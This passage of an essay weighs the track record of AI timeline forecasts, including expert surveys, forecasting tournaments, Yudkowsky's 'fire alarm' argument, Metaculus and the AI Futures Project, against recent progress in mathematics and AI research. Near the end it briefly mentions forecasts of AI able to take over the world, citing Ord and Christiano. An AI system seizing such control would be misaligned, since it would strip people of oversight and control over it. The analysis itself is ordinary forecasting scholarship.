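We can't judge the 2047 date yet, but researchers in the same surveys also gave dates for specific tasks, and several of those forecasts can now be checked. The first five dates in the table come from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from their 2023 survey. Each date is the year in which the pooled forecast reached a 50% probability.

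| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Later. People still won that year's contest against the programs |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | Early 2022 | Later. A record-setting robot in October 2022 took up to two minutes per garment |
| Outplay professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard games |
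| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Late 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper; the top student had 90 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | 2026, with Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November |

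Even with perfect forecasts, about half the tasks would arrive after their 50% dates, so the two late ones don't count against the researchers. Six tasks are too few to measure accuracy properly, and only 24 to 52 people answered each task question in 2016. But small samples don't easily explain two misses of 24 years or more, both in mathematics.

The scoring is a little unfair in places. Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2023 to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. No leading lab has put much effort into Angry Birds, so it may have been feasible long before anybody did it. By the same definition, the tasks that were done earlier than forecast were feasible even earlier than the table shows.

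The researchers' forecasts about mathematics did not become more accurate as the event approached. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for the same kind of problem. That was later than the 2023 answer, even though the event was less than two years away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance in any one year, and it happened in roughly the first year.

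One of the 2016 forecasts is harder to score. Respondents were asked when AI would routinely both come up with and prove theorems good enough for top journals, and their pooled answer was 2059. AI systems can now do the proving, but people still choose most of the statements to prove, so perhaps half of the task has been achieved early.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting skill didn't help much either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Four concerned AI results, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

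| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because better language models produced all of them. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to get all four wrong, so together the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The product of the four ratios, about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view over the superforecasters', therefore overstates the evidence.

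The same people were too optimistic about other technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be capturing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't consistently underestimate technology, and it would be a mistake to adjust every forecast toward faster progress because they underestimated AI.

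Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend line. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress have to choose which trend to extend. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. The faster rate continued. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had run into the same problem with forecasts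 he commissioned in 2021 of the best MATH score in June 2022. The forecasters, who had prize money at stake, predicted about 13%, but a Google model scored 50%.

Forecasters have made smaller errors in predicting AI's effects on the economy. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But they underestimated revenue. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

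### What the misses imply for HLMI

One rough way to adjust the HLMI forecast is to shorten the wait by the same proportion as for tasks that came early. For example, if researchers expected a task to take ten years and it took five, halving the 24-year wait for HLMI in the 2023 survey would give a date of 2035. The table shows the results of this calculation for five of the tasks.

| Task | Expected wait | Actual wait | HLMI date if its wait changes in proportion |
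|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 5.6 years | More than 6.4 years | After 2051 |
| School essay | 9.6 years | 6.5 years | 2040 |
| Atari games | 8.8 years | 3.8 years | 2034 |
| Putnam contest | 33.8 years | 9.5 years | 2030 |
| Long-standing mathematical problem | 27 years | 3 years | Mid-2026 |

The answers run from mid-2026, which has passed, to after 2051. The method doesn't work, mainly because HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task comes last. If that task is wiring a house, solving the Riemann hypothesis 24 years early doesn't make HLMI arrive any sooner.

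The early tasks also have a lot in common. Language models improved at both essays and mathematics because developers trained them on huge amounts of text and then, for mathematics, on answers a program could check. Laundry offers no comparable supply of training data and no answers that a program can easily check. Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal about the tasks this method suits from its unexpected success, but less about other tasks.

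Still, the misses are some reason to move the HLMI forecast earlier. In the 2023 survey, solving a long-standing mathematical problem had the latest date of all 39 tasks, followed by proving publishable theorems, at 22 years. Of the tasks that remain, researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper has the latest date, at 19 years, followed by wiring, at 17. A forecaster who dated HLMI by the last task on the list would have moved it from 2050 to 2042. If the mathematics came early partly because AI research in general is going faster than researchers expected, the dates for the remaining tasks should move earlier too.

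How far errors in the task forecasts should shift the HLMI date depends on how respondents arrived at that date. The surveys suggest that most didn't build it from the tasks. If so, the task errors are only indirect evidence about it. They show that respondents were poor judges of speed in the area they knew best, which is a reason to trust 2047 less but not, by itself, a reason to pick a particular earlier year.

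### Predictions before the surveys

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a longer track record, a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the recent ones. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

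The finding about experts was a mistake. Katja Grace pointed out in 2016 that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. They agreed that they had misread it. People still cite the result as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of timing, but the data can't show whether they do.

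The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years does hold up. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is near enough to attract interest and money but far enough away that nobody will check. The 2023 survey's forecast of 24 years falls in this range, but the 1972 survey gave 50 years and the 2016 survey 45, so surveyed researchers have usually not followed the pattern. People who volunteer a prediction in a book or lecture are probably more excited about AI than those who answer a questionnaire, which would explain some of the difference.

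In the exponential model of missing ideas, a well-informed forecaster would always give the same number of years. So repeated forecasts of "about 20 years" could come from people who understood the problem but had no way to predict when the missing idea would arrive, or from people who were just guessing. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive mostly reflect how hard AI feels today. A researcher who spends the day struggling to make a system do something simple imagines building AGI with her current tools, has no idea how, and says it is decades away. But whoever builds AGI will have better tools, and may easily do things that are impossible now. Yudkowsky also argued that the work would feel hopeless to most researchers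 until shortly before somebody succeeded.

He gave examples of leading figures who misjudged their own fields. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%, and in 1942 he was running the first reactor.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said that programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Levesque's trophy-and-suitcase tests of language understanding. The panellists had been much more confident that AGI was decades away, although a two-year forecast about one test should be easier to make. A language model reached 90%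 in 2019, about when the two years ran out.

If Yudkowsky is right about how experts think, their saying that AGI is decades away is almost no evidence that it is. Suppose experts would say "decades away" 95% of the time if AGI really were decades away, and 80% of the time if it were five years away. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely before hearing experts say "decades away" should then lower the chance of the five-year case only from 50% to about 46%.

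The best reply to Yudkowsky's examples is that they show experts' dates are uninformative, not that they are too late. Researchers have also predicted advances far too early. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had just seen computers prove theorems and play games, and presumably the rest felt within reach. Researchers were also too early about laundry, though that is a smaller example. Yudkowsky's examples are also all technologies that arrived, and a fair test would include those that felt decades away and were, such as fusion power. Yudkowsky said he wasn't claiming AGI was near, only that people would probably not know if it was.

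Grace and colleagues offered a different reply in their 2016 survey. They wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over long periods has been surprisingly regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. Experts could indeed use that regularity without knowing where the next advance would come from, but the record on mathematics suggests that they mostly didn't. It would have been hard to arrive at 2054 by extending the trend in mathematics scores from 2022 to late 2024.

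After ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. This fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well, since the shift came when AI started to feel easy. It also shows that experts eventually respond to evidence, but not whether they respond early enough to be useful.

### Forecasts outside the surveys

Most other groups now give much earlier dates than the surveys. They are also forecasting different events.

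| Forecaster | Event | Date | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2047 (median) | Late 2023 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, as most of the panel judges it | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Spring 2026 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | 2038 (median) | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | A single system that passes four tests | April 2030 | Late 2026 |
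| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build a track record. About 1,900 forecasters have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett (2020) wrote, and their estimate is 15 April 2030. In October 2025, the estimate was October 2033. The expected wait has fallen from eight years to less than three and a half in about a year.

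The forecasters don't agree closely on the date. Late in October 2025, a related question by Anthony (2020) listed the general AI estimate as June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a much smaller prediction market with the same criteria, has had an expected date of 2036. Some of that gap arises because an expected date is an average, and a few very late possibilities pull an average later than a median.

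The criteria are also easier to meet than those for HLMI. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to show that it is a machine. It also has to do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system could do all of this and still be unable to run a café or wire a house. But because the system has to assemble the car, the question isn't purely about cognitive work.

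The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has the earliest dates. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In November the group went much further, forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

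Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. METR also guessed that AI caused 80% of that acceleration. If the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

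Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the new figure. Extending the recent growth in research judgment in a straight line gave mid-2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The runs of their model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. Several of these methods depend on the same few figures from one company, so they differ less than they appear to. The group said it had wanted to publish quickly and might have made some errors.

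In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings on how much AI speeds up AI research, but thinks people have read too much into them. People who expect superintelligence to take longer mostly accept that AI could speed up AI research, but doubt that this would soon lead to superintelligence. An automated researcher might still need data from hospitals, courts and building sites that nobody has collected, and METR's study contains no evidence on whether it would. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration.

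This is again a disagreement about whether ideas are missing. If one method of learning can pick up any kind of work, automated researchers will improve it quickly and AI will then learn the remaining tasks. But if learning from long, messy jobs needs an idea or a kind of data that AI research doesn't supply, research could become extremely fast while HLMI stayed years away. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 and HLMI in the 2040s without contradiction.

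The group's record so far is better than most, though its forecasts have tended to be too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. But grading the early part of the scenario can't test the jump, which depends on AI speeding up AI research far more than it has yet.

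Company leaders have given similar dates. In February 2026 Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% sure there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take one to three. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

How well AI company leaders have forecast depends on how strictly they are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts three of their forecasts for 2025 as misses. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code, Altman expected agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human. The site grades only the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than the leaders' average. Todd grades the leaders more leniently, by how late they were. He estimates that anyone who expected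 their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

Incentives and selection could explain part of the gap between these groups and the surveys. Company leaders need investors and staff, and early dates help attract both. The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause or slow AI development, which is easier to argue for if superintelligence is close, though its members would lose credibility if 2027 passed uneventfully. Metaculus attracts people who follow AI news closely, and they face little immediate penalty for being wrong because its question may not resolve for years. AI Impacts' respondents had less of a stake in the answer, but they spent only a few minutes on it and had no reward for accuracy.

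The surveys also predate most of the events of 2026, whereas the other forecasters have revised their forecasts in response to the news. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the revisions that followed METR's study. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who made the case for prosaic AGI ten years earlier, thinks AI could be in a position to take over within six to 12 months. If AI Impacts repeated its survey this month, the date would very likely be earlier than 2047, but nobody knows by how much. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and their median was 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, METR measured 3.1 hours, but the same experts still gave 2050 for AGI.

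Toby Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and is unusual mainly for its wide 80% range. The range runs from about three years to more than 100, so it contains nearly every date in the table. Ord thinks the best short answer to when transformative AI will arrive is "we don't know". His forecast is compatible with one missing idea that someone finds next year, or with several that take until the 22nd century.

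Ord and the AI Futures Project disagree about the next year or so. His range implies a chance of about 10% by mid-2029, while the group gives 35–65% for a fairly similar event before 2028. If we take 10% and 50% as round numbers, the arrival of such a system before 2028 would favour the group's view by five to one. If none arrives by then, the evidence would favour Ord by only 1.8 to one (90% against 50%). That would count against the earliest forecasts but do little to support mid-century ones.
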